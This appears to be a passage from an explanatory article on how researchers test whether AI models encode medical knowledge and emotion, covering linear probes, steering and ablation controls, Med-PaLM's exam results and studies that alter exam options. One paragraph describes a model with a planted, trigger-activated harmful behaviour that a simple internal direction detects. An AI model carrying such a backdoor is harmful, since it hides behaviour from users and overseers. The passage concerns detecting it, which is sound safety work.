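# Do large AI models encode medical knowledge and emotion, and how is this tested?

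## What it means for a model to encode something, and how this is tested

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model, which predicts the next piece of a text; others take in speech, images or wearable-sensor readings. People ask language models medical questions, describe symptoms to them and write to them in distress, and many researchers now study what happens inside the models when they do. Much of this research uses the verb "encode". For example, the 2023 paper behind Google's medical model Med-PaLM is titled "Large language models encode clinical knowledge". Researchers at Anthropic have also described "emotion vectors" inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

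Researchers use "encode" for claims of very different strength. They may mean that a model passes a medical exam, that a small classifier can be trained to identify dangerous cases from the model's internal numbers, or that changing those numbers changes the model's advice. Good evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a fixed list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers open up. At every layer the model revises the list at each token position in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, so that the list at "pain" can come to reflect the "no" in front of it. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Neither step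 overwrites what was there; each adds its result on top. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update in this form, leaving out a rescaling step:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update

The list hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, also called an activation. In a mid-sized model it contains around four thousand numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In chat models, information flows only forward through the text, so only the final position can draw on all of a patient's note. Researchers who want a single point per note therefore use the hidden state there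 or average the hidden states across all tokens.

After training, the model's weights, the numbers that govern every update to its hidden states, stay fixed. The same text therefore produces the same hidden states each time, which limits what a classifier of hidden states can show.

### Facts, patients and concepts

Aspirin raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. A question about this general fact doesn't contain the answer, so whatever lets a model answer correctly must come from its training. By contrast, the evidence that a particular patient is in danger, or that a particular speaker is sad, is in the text the model has just processed. A program with no medical knowledge could often detect the danger by searching for "collapsed" and "unresponsive".

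Fear is a concept, which Barez and colleagues define roughly as a separable piece of information that stays recognisably the same across contexts. A ghost story, a leaflet on phobias and a patient's account of a panic attack all involve fear. A model can represent the concept when nobody in the conversation is afraid, and the representation is no evidence that the model feels anything.

Each of these needs its own test. For general facts, researchers reword the question in case the model has memorised a particular version of it. For one person's condition, they have to find out how much can be inferred from the wording alone. For a concept, they test whether the same internal pattern appears in contexts that otherwise have little in common. A single piece of triage advice (triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care) can depend on all three: the concept of urgency, this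 patient's jaw pain, and the fact that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack.

### Recoverable, used, stated

Information is *recoverable* if a separate, simple classifier can read it from the model's hidden states on examples the classifier was not trained on. A model *uses* the information if altering it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way, and by more than a matched control alteration does. A model *states* the information if its answer includes that information when asked.

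A model can have one of these properties without the others. A hospital computer might log the room temperature beside every pulse reading, and an auditor could recover the temperature years later even if no doctor ever used it. A model's hidden states can likewise contain information that the model doesn't use. A model can also use information without stating it, as when a patient's sex influences its recommendation but its written explanation mentions only symptoms. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model held a correct answer internally but generated a wrong one. Because of this gap, researchers look inside medical models instead of only marking their answers.

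### The methods

The simplest method is to ask the model questions and grade its answers. This is the only direct test of what a model states, but it does not examine the model's internals and covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A model may answer correctly because it memorized the exam question or used a clue in the answer options, and it may encode the relevant information even when it answers incorrectly.

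To look inside, researchers most often train a linear probe. They run some hundreds or thousands of notes through the model, save the hidden state h of each note at one layer, and attach a human label, say 1 for urgent and 0 for routine. Then they fit a small classifier to these pairs while the model itself stays unchanged. In its logistic form the probe computes

p(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

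Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the total. Training sets w and b so that p is high for urgent notes and low for routine ones. The probability is one half where w·h + b = 0, which is a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. Researchers prefer a probe this simple because it can do little computation of its own. If it classifies the notes accurately, the hidden state probably contains the information in a fairly direct form.

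Researchers score the probe on notes it was not trained on, often by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen urgent note gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In a clinic where most notes are routine, a probe can get high accuracy by labeling every note routine, but this does not raise its AUROC.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. One averages the hidden states of the urgent notes, averages those of the routine notes, and subtracts:

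v = mean(h of urgent notes) − mean(h of routine notes)

The result is a direction along which urgency, or something that goes with it, increases. The method has variants for more than two classes. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, derived directions for eight emotions by taking the mean for each emotion and subtracting the average of the other seven means.

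Probes and mean differences find only what researchers have named and labelled beforehand, a limitation that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, counts among its basic ones. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second network that converts each hidden state h into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds h from z. Training in the standard version minimises

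‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy and the right-hand term penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each hidden state with a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most. They can misidentify the concept, and the training can also go wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10% and 50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder almost never activate, and a specific feature sometimes takes over cases that a more general feature should cover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a logistic probe, raw mean differences and sparse-autoencoder directions side by side on hospital discharge notes, so their paper is useful for comparing these methods.

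All of these only read. Steering and ablation interfere with the computation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state,

h′ = h + αv

and the model carries on from the altered state, with α setting the strength of the push. Ablation takes a direction out by subtracting the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering asks whether adding the direction is enough to move the output. Ablation asks whether the output depended on it.

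### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden state had only two numbers, and the model processed four notes. The two urgent notes produced the states (3,1) and (2,2), and the two routine notes produced (0,1) and (1,2).

The urgent notes average (2.5, 1.5) and the routine notes average (0.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2,0). A note's score is its dot product with (2,0), which is twice its first number, so the second number has no effect. The point halfway between the averages, (1.5, 1.5), scores 3, which is the boundary between urgent and routine. In the logistic formula, this boundary corresponds to w = (2,0) and b = −3.

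A new note at (2.2, 0.4) scores 4.4. This is above 3, so the classifier labels the note urgent, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 0.80.

The four original notes also show how AUROC works. The urgent notes score 6 and 4 and the routine notes 0 and 2, so the urgent note scores higher in all four possible pairings and the AUROC is 1.0. If the second number were the score instead, both the urgent and the routine notes would score 1 and 2. The urgent note would then score higher in one pairing, lower in one and the same in two. Since a tie counts half, the AUROC would be 0.5.

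The routine note at (1,2) scores 2, and its probability of being urgent is 0.27. Steering it by adding half of the direction (α = 0.5) moves it to (2,2), where it scores 4 and the probability is 0.73. It has crossed the boundary and is now at the same point as one of the urgent notes. A push of the same length in an unrelated direction, (0,1), would have moved it to (1,3) and left its score at 2. Ablation removes the direction by setting the first number of every note to zero. The urgent notes then lie at (0,1) and (0,2), and so do the routine ones, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart.

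So far this is only arithmetic on the classifier's score, and the result would be the same if the model never used its first number. The actual experiment is to let the model continue from the steered state and see whether its advice changes from "book an appointment" to "call an ambulance".

### What a hidden state can and cannot contain

The model computes the hidden state from the text by a fixed procedure. Processing can lose information about a label but cannot create any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this result, the data-processing inequality, to probing. Write T for the label, S for the text and I for mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

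I(T; hidden states) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two texts produce the same hidden states, which is a mild assumption, the text could in principle be recovered from its hidden states, so both contain the same information. Finding "information about urgency" in a model's hidden states is therefore not a discovery, since the note already contained just as much. Belinkov describes several studies in which probes decoded a good deal even from untrained models with randomised weights.

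In information theory, a question about warfarin and aspirin contains its own answer, because the question and the facts of pharmacology together determine it. The inequality therefore applies to general facts too. This sounds odd because the measure ignores the work of deriving the answer, which is most of what people mean by knowledge. A probe can show how accessible the model has made the information, which Pimentel and colleagues call "ease of extraction".

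Information is easier to read from some layers of a model than others, and accessibility does not always increase with depth. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identified the token at a given position very well in the earliest layers and least well around the middle of the network. A probe can also be too strong to reveal such variation. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a logistic probe on all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state distinguished two kinds of task with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, because surface words such as "True" and "False" already separated them. The perfect score therefore could not be used to locate where in the model anything happened. Results did vary by layer with a weaker measure, which used a single number per hidden state and compared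 it with 22 random directions.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure how easily a property can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The message is longer if extracting the property takes a complicated probe or many examples, even if the final accuracy is the same.

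### Has the probe just learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a more practical worry. Given enough flexibility and enough training examples, a probe can work out the labels by itself, with the hidden states serving only to tell it which word it is looking at. Their remedy was to give the probe a nonsense version of the same job. In the real task, the probe had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task each word of the vocabulary got one of the 45 labels at random and kept it wherever it appeared. Nothing about language helps with that; the probe has to memorise. Hewitt and Liang then defined

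selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe using hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one additional layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the more flexible one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

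Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to the whole approach of penalising probes for memorising words, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. They argued that measuring how much information the hidden states hold requires the strongest probe available, since a weak one underestimates the amount. This seems right for that purpose, but it helps less with a medical model. Its hidden states can't hold more information about a patient than the patient's note does, and the interesting claim is that the model has made a danger easy to read from them.

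Control tasks are also harder to apply to health and emotion. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Urgency is a property of a whole note, and few notes ever recur. Researchers commonly shuffle the labels instead. They randomly reassign the same urgent and routine labels to the notes and train the same probe again, which should now score about 0.5 on unseen notes. If it scores higher, something in the procedure is inflating the result, such as trying thirty layers on the test notes and reporting the best. Shuffling cannot detect a probe that relies on the wording of the notes, because it also breaks the link between wording and label.

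A better control shuffles labels only among examples that match on a suspected shortcut, to test whether the probe detects anything more. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would correct a wrong answer when copied into another run. States from early positions do this more often than states from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The probes with real labels still outperformed the control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. A medical study could similarly shuffle labels only within each hospital or department.

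### Wording, and other things that travel with the label

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) write, "A high decoding score tells us only that information is available". They imagine a probe that predicts grammatical category from hidden states with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may be identifying the word and predicting the category from that.

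Probe results can be compared with a word-based baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the input, for example as a count of how often each occurs. A probe that does no better gives no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond the wording. The gain over a baseline can be small. Pimentel and colleagues compared the hidden states of BERT, an older language model from Google, with fixed word vectors that don't depend on the sentence. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states yielded more information in only five of eleven languages, and the gain stayed below 9%. For grammatical relations between words, where context should matter much more, the gain was at most 12%.

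Shen and colleagues suggest reversing the usual probe. They predict hidden states from known features, such as word identity and grammatical role, rather than predicting labels from hidden states. They then remove one set of features at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Grammar contributed information that the words alone did not. As the researchers point out, the method is only observational and cannot show what the model does with this information.

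Words are only one of the things that may correlate with a label. Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* why no ranking metric can rule out the others. Let T be 1 for an urgent note and 0 for a routine one, and let N be 1 if the note comes from an ambulance crew and 0 otherwise. (The algebra is Klein's, with the ambulance crew invented as an illustration.) Consider two scores, T and T + 0.5N. Under the second, every urgent note gets at least 1 and every routine note at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every urgent note above every routine one and have an AUROC of 1.0, but the second score is 0.5 higher when an ambulance crew writes up the same patient.

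Klein measured how often real probes behave like the mixed score. In one test, probes were trained to predict a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews in which opinions of service and food agreed nine times in ten. Klein then tested them on reviews in which human writers had changed only the opinion of the food. Among probes statistically tied with the best in AUROC, that edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in another. In a second test, on short biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing the person's gender moved the "occupation" score by up to 42% of the distance between the two occupations. When the two attributes were no longer correlated in the training data, most of the systematic shift disappeared in the biographies, and much of it in the restaurant reviews.

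Edits like these, which change only the suspected nuisance, are about the most direct check available, but someone has to think of the nuisance first. Testing on text from a new source guards against some of the shortcuts nobody has thought of. Researchers apply the probe or direction to the new text without refitting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied directions from discharge notes to questions written by patients, and Khan and colleagues applied classifiers trained on tweets and film reviews to Amazon product reviews. This exposes a shortcut that depends on one hospital's template, but not one that works everywhere, such as the word "unresponsive".

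### From readable to used

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information. They trained a linear probe for some property of words in BERT and projected the probe's directions out of the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing by more than about a percentage point, then had BERT predict words from the cleaned hidden states. Because any damage to a hidden state might hurt prediction, they also removed an equal number of random directions instead, for comparison.

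Before any removal BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
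| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about coarse part of speech lowered the model's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than five. A probe could identify phrase boundaries well above the guessing rate, but removing that information did not reduce prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removal reduced prediction accuracy.

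The top row shows why the random control matters. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving so few that the random control damaged prediction almost as much. Elazar and colleagues also ran a second control, in which they gave the removed label back to the model and retrained the last step. This fully restored prediction for coarse part of speech but restored only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also erased other information.

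The negative result is also limited because it concerns only the final hidden states, just before BERT outputs a word, and BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries did lower its score by about a point. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the model ignored the information, since a copy may survive elsewhere or another route may lead to the same output.

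In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues asked the same question about a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke the hidden state into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and once by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Switching off features that were in both lists flipped the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Switching off the same number of features that were only in the probe's list flipped about 6% of answers, and switching off random features flipped 1%.

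Some of that gap comes from the design, because a feature had to affect the output to make the shared list. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. Removing the probe-only features, however, shifted the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Tiwari and colleagues say selection contributes to this difference too, because they picked the probe-only features for their alignment with the probe.

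Steering needs random controls just as much, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. The random pushes must also be the same size as the ones being tested. Khan and colleagues steered with pushes of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the hidden state's length and applied pushes of the same length in fifty random directions. For ablation, they found that removing equal numbers of dimensions was not a fair comparison, because some directions carry far more of the hidden state than others. They therefore adjusted the fraction removed for each text until the ablation and its control changed the hidden state by the same amount. Even well-controlled steering supports only a narrow conclusion, because a direction that steers a behaviour may be one of several internal representations of it and need not be the main one, as Barez and colleagues note.

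For some purposes, it does not matter whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a model in which researchers had planted a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger set off. A simple mean-difference direction recognised the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, which made it a valuable alarm whether or not the model relied on that direction. A hospital could use a probe in a similar way to flag urgent messages. It would not need to understand the model's inner workings, but it would need to test whether the probe transfers to its own patients' messages and the way they are worded.

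## Medical exam questions, and what happens when they are altered

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the Med-PaLM paper Google released in December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues used the simplest method, asking questions and grading the answers. Despite the word "encode" in the title, they trained no probes and examined no hidden states. The scores are long out of date, but later studies still use the paper's question sets.

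### Google's Med-PaLM paper

Singhal and colleagues gathered seven question sets under the name MultiMedQA. Four are multiple choice. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a next step. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and mostly ask for single facts. Each PubMedQA question comes with a study's abstract and is answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The fourth set consists of questions on medical and biological topics from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The other three sets contain questions from the public, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", and need free-text answers.

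MedQA questions don't include the medical facts needed to answer them, while each PubMedQA question comes with an abstract containing the evidence. A good PubMedQA score therefore mainly shows that the model can read an abstract.

Singhal and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM on the exams. Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM with extra training in following instructions. They gave it no further medical training and varied only the prompting. Few-shot prompting places a few solved questions before the new one. Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to those examples, so that the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. With self-consistency, the model writes eleven separate chains of reasoning, and the most common answer is taken as final.

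Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA with either few-shot or chain-of-thought prompting, and 67.6% with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers. The best earlier model had scored 50.3%. On PubMedQA, self-consistency lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%. When the MedQA questions had five options instead of four, the best score was 62.0%. The weights were the same throughout, so the 67.6% score depends on the prompting method and question format as well as the model, and does not measure how much medical knowledge the model contains.

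Comparing model sizes gives better evidence about stored knowledge. All three sizes of PaLM were trained on a single pass through the same text. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 25.7% on MedQA, about the same as guessing, and the 540-billion-parameter version scored 58.9%. The larger model had evidently retained more of the text, or could use it better.

Flan-PaLM did much worse on questions from the public. A panel of clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its free-text answers agreed with the scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues then turned it into Med-PaLM using what they called instruction prompt tuning. They placed a short list of vectors in front of every input and trained only those vectors, not the model's weights, on 40 example questions with answers written by clinicians.

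Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 questions without knowing who or what had written them. One clinician rated each answer.

| Clinicians' judgement (% of answers) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
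| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Forty examples can't teach a model much medicine, so most of the knowledge in Med-PaLM's answers must already have been available in Flan-PaLM, though missing from its answers. Some of the improvement in the ratings may be due to style. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning produced longer, more detailed answers, which would explain both the fewer omissions and the slightly higher rate of errors. Either way, the clinicians' ratings of Flan-PaLM were a poor measure of the answers it could produce.

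### What "encode" rested on

Singhal and colleagues inferred that the models encode clinical knowledge. Their evidence was the models' correct answers, the rise in scores with model size, and the clinicians' ratings. They also had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA question 41 times and measured how often the answers agreed. When they dropped the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. They concluded that language models "seem to encode uncertainty about their knowledge". Both conclusions are based on the models' outputs.

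A model has to draw on something from its training to answer a question about general facts correctly. That could be the fact itself, a memorised exam question, or a general skill at spotting the right option.

Singhal and colleagues concluded that memorisation alone did not explain why larger models did better. They cited the original PaLM paper, where the gap between the small and large models was similar on test sets that overlapped with the training data and on test sets with the overlap removed. This comparison doesn't show how many of the correct MedQA answers came from leaked questions, or whether the models used clues in the answer options.

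### Scores in late 2026

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models from six companies on 3,076 questions in September 2026. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7% on MedQA. The weakest scored 67.5%, which is above the exam's 60% pass mark and almost exactly Flan-PaLM's record. On MedMCQA, the best score was 83.8%, compared with 57.6% for Flan-PaLM.

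Scores on PubMedQA have hardly risen, from 79.0% for Flan-PaLM to 81.6% for the best model in 2026. Singhal and colleagues had already suspected a ceiling, because a single human annotator agrees with the official answers only 78.0% of the time. A benchmark like this is no longer useful for comparing good models, even if newer ones know more.

Researchers have also moved to tests that more closely resemble a doctor's work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The person or AI system making the diagnosis has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer, without a list of options to choose from.

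*Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency-department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

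These strong results rule out the idea that medical AI is only good at multiple-choice exams. They are weaker evidence of what a particular model stores, because MAI-DxO is a procedure wrapped around a language model. In the 2025 preprint, it raised the accuracy of ready-made models by an average of 11 percentage points, so some of the 83% comes from how the system organises the work. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist teams a hospital would bring to such cases, and the patients were simulated. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

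### An exam about an organ that does not exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model can get on a medical exam without the relevant medical knowledge, using an invented organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of the organ's discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in all. The same models translated everything into French.

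The models averaged 63.8% on the exam without ever seeing the textbooks, while random guessing would give 25%. Two physicians answered 100 of the English questions and each got 27%. They found the questions well made, rating them 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 on average, but said they had to guess because their medical training didn't apply.

A little arithmetic shows how large this effect is. Suppose clues give away the answer to a share *c* of the questions and a model guesses on the rest. Its expected score is then

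c + (1 − c)/4

A score of 63.8% gives a *c* of about 0.52, which means the models did as well as if the clues had determined the answers to about half the questions.

To find out what the clues were, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the answer options without the questions. They compared the length of the options it chose with that of the others, and read samples of its written reasoning. They concluded that models often relied on superficial cues, test-taking strategies and invented reasoning.

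The result doesn't carry over directly to real exams. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and they may phrase correct options differently from wrong ones. Other language models could detect this difference more easily than physicians could. Griot and colleagues used two question-writing models and shuffled the options, which guards against the quirks of a single model but not against patterns that language models share. Some of the 63.8% may also reflect real knowledge of how hormones, receptors and diseases usually fit together, so subtracting the Glianorex score from a MedQA score wouldn't give a reliable measure of medical knowledge. The experiment does show that a model can score far above chance, on questions that physicians consider well written, without having any of the facts the questions ask about.

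Training on exam-style questions apparently raised exam scores more than training on medical texts did. In earlier work that Griot and colleagues also mention, Meerkat-7B, which was trained on such questions, improved on its base model by 18.6% on medical benchmarks. Meditron-7B, which was trained on a much larger collection of medical texts, improved by only 4%.

### Changing or removing the options

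A smaller alteration keeps the question but replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis from the case should find it missing from the list and choose the new option. A model that looks for the most familiar pairing of symptoms and disease will tend to choose one of the wrong answers. Griot and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which models had trouble recognising that no option was correct or that a question lacked the information needed to answer it. Failing this test doesn't prove that a model is matching patterns, because "none of the above" is seldom right in ordinary exams, and a model that can work out the diagnosis could still have learned to avoid that option.

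Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options altogether from questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice questions for the US exam. The models they tested had to write an answer, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether it matched the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Losing the chance to guess explains only a small part of this drop. By the same formula as before, a model that scores 82.3% with four options by knowing some answers and guessing the others would know about 76%. The score fell another 25 points, partly because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, for people as well as for models, and partly because options let a test-taker reach the answer by elimination.

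However, some questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes in a fetus, and all four are linked to it. Without the list, a model could name a valid finding that was not on it, and the judge would mark the answer wrong. So 50.9% is probably too low an estimate of what the models know, and 82.3% is too high. The choice between options and free text also matters in tests of triage advice.

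Newer models seem to share these weaknesses. Every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 lost accuracy without the answer options. The two largest drops were in Google's MedGemma models, which specialise in medicine and date from May 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released ten months earlier, lost less. Specialised training may have taught the MedGemma models a good deal about the format of medical exams, as it did for Meerkat.

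Larger models' scores seem to drop less when the question set changes. All fourteen models scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, but the gap averaged 7.7 points for the larger model from each company and 12.3 for the smaller one.

### Leaked questions

MedQA and MedMCQA have been on the internet for years, with answers. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on a given question. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this indirectly by showing each model only a question's four answer options and asking it to write the question. A model that reproduces the details of a particular patient from four drug names was probably trained on that question.

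The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four. Nananukul and Kejriwal then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on those it could not. Accuracy held up on the questions the models could not reconstruct, where it should have collapsed if high scores depended on memorised questions.

The test can err in both directions, as Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge. One MedQA question has the options amantadine, ribavirin, acyclovir, levodopa and zidovudine. Four of these are antivirals and two treat Parkinson's disease, with only amantadine in both groups. Anyone who knows the drugs could guess that the question concerns a patient with Parkinson's symptoms who improves on an antiviral, which it does. Reconstructing this question would therefore show knowledge of pharmacology. Conversely, a model may have seen a question often enough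 to favour the right option without being able to recite the case. Accuracy held steady on questions that were not reconstructed, so word-for-word memory probably doesn't explain most of a 94.7% score. Fainter traces of the questions could still contribute, but this method can't detect them.

### Asking for the facts directly

Medical codes avoid several of these difficulties. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 gives every disease a short code, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes. Nobody can work out the full code from knowledge of the disease, and with thousands of codes, a guess is very unlikely to be right. A model that gives the right code without looking it up has almost certainly learned it from its training text.

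Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, tested eight open models on five classification systems. They asked the models to give the code for each entry's official description, and the description for each code. By "probing" they mean questioning a model that has no access to outside sources; they trained no linear probes. The largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 70B, did best overall. With no solved examples in the prompt, it answered exactly right in the following shares of cases.

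| Classification | Entries | Code from description | Description from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (diseases) | 12,542 | 31.9% | 17.0% |
| ATC (drugs) | 6,799 | 28.0% | 3.4% |
| Gene Ontology (gene functions) | 42,271 | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| ICF (functioning and disability) | 1,374 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| ICD-11 (diseases, newer version) | 30,966 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

ICD-10 and ICD-11 cover much the same diseases, so a hundredfold difference between the model's results on the two can hardly reflect what it knows about those diseases. Lunardi and colleagues attribute the failure on ICD-11 to its recent introduction, which means that it rarely appears in training text.

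Knowledge of medical codes also seems to have little to do with exam skill. MedGemma 27B got at most 7.2% of the ICD-10 codes right, but in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests the same model scored 84.7% across the exam questions, ahead of two far larger general models.

Disease classifications are arranged as trees or networks, with related diseases close together. In 290 of 320 comparisons, the models' wrong codes were significantly closer to the correct entry than randomly picked codes were. A model may have learned roughly where a disease belongs without learning its exact code.

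Llama 3.1 70B wrote the exact official description for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but when shown those descriptions, it surprisingly failed to give the code for 1,189 of them, more than half. Lunardi and colleagues suspect the "reversal curse", a known tendency of language models trained on "A is B" to fail when given B and asked for A. The model clearly encoded the link between code and disease for those 1,189 entries, even though asking for the code did not bring it out, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

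A hospital would connect its model to the official list, which makes the task nearly trivial. The models in this test were fairly small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current models encode. How the scores varied with direction and with the age of the classification is more interesting than the scores themselves.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is the largest vocabulary that records how medical concepts are related. It combines many medical vocabularies and lists links such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. In *Evaluating Medical Knowledge in Large Language Models through Probing with the UMLS*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT and Llama 2 predict the concepts along chains of these links. ChatGPT scored highest, but its F-scores were modest. An F-score falls when a model names wrong concepts or misses right ones.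 A model that passes a medical exam can therefore still miss or misstate relations that medical textbooks spell out.

### Frequency in the training text

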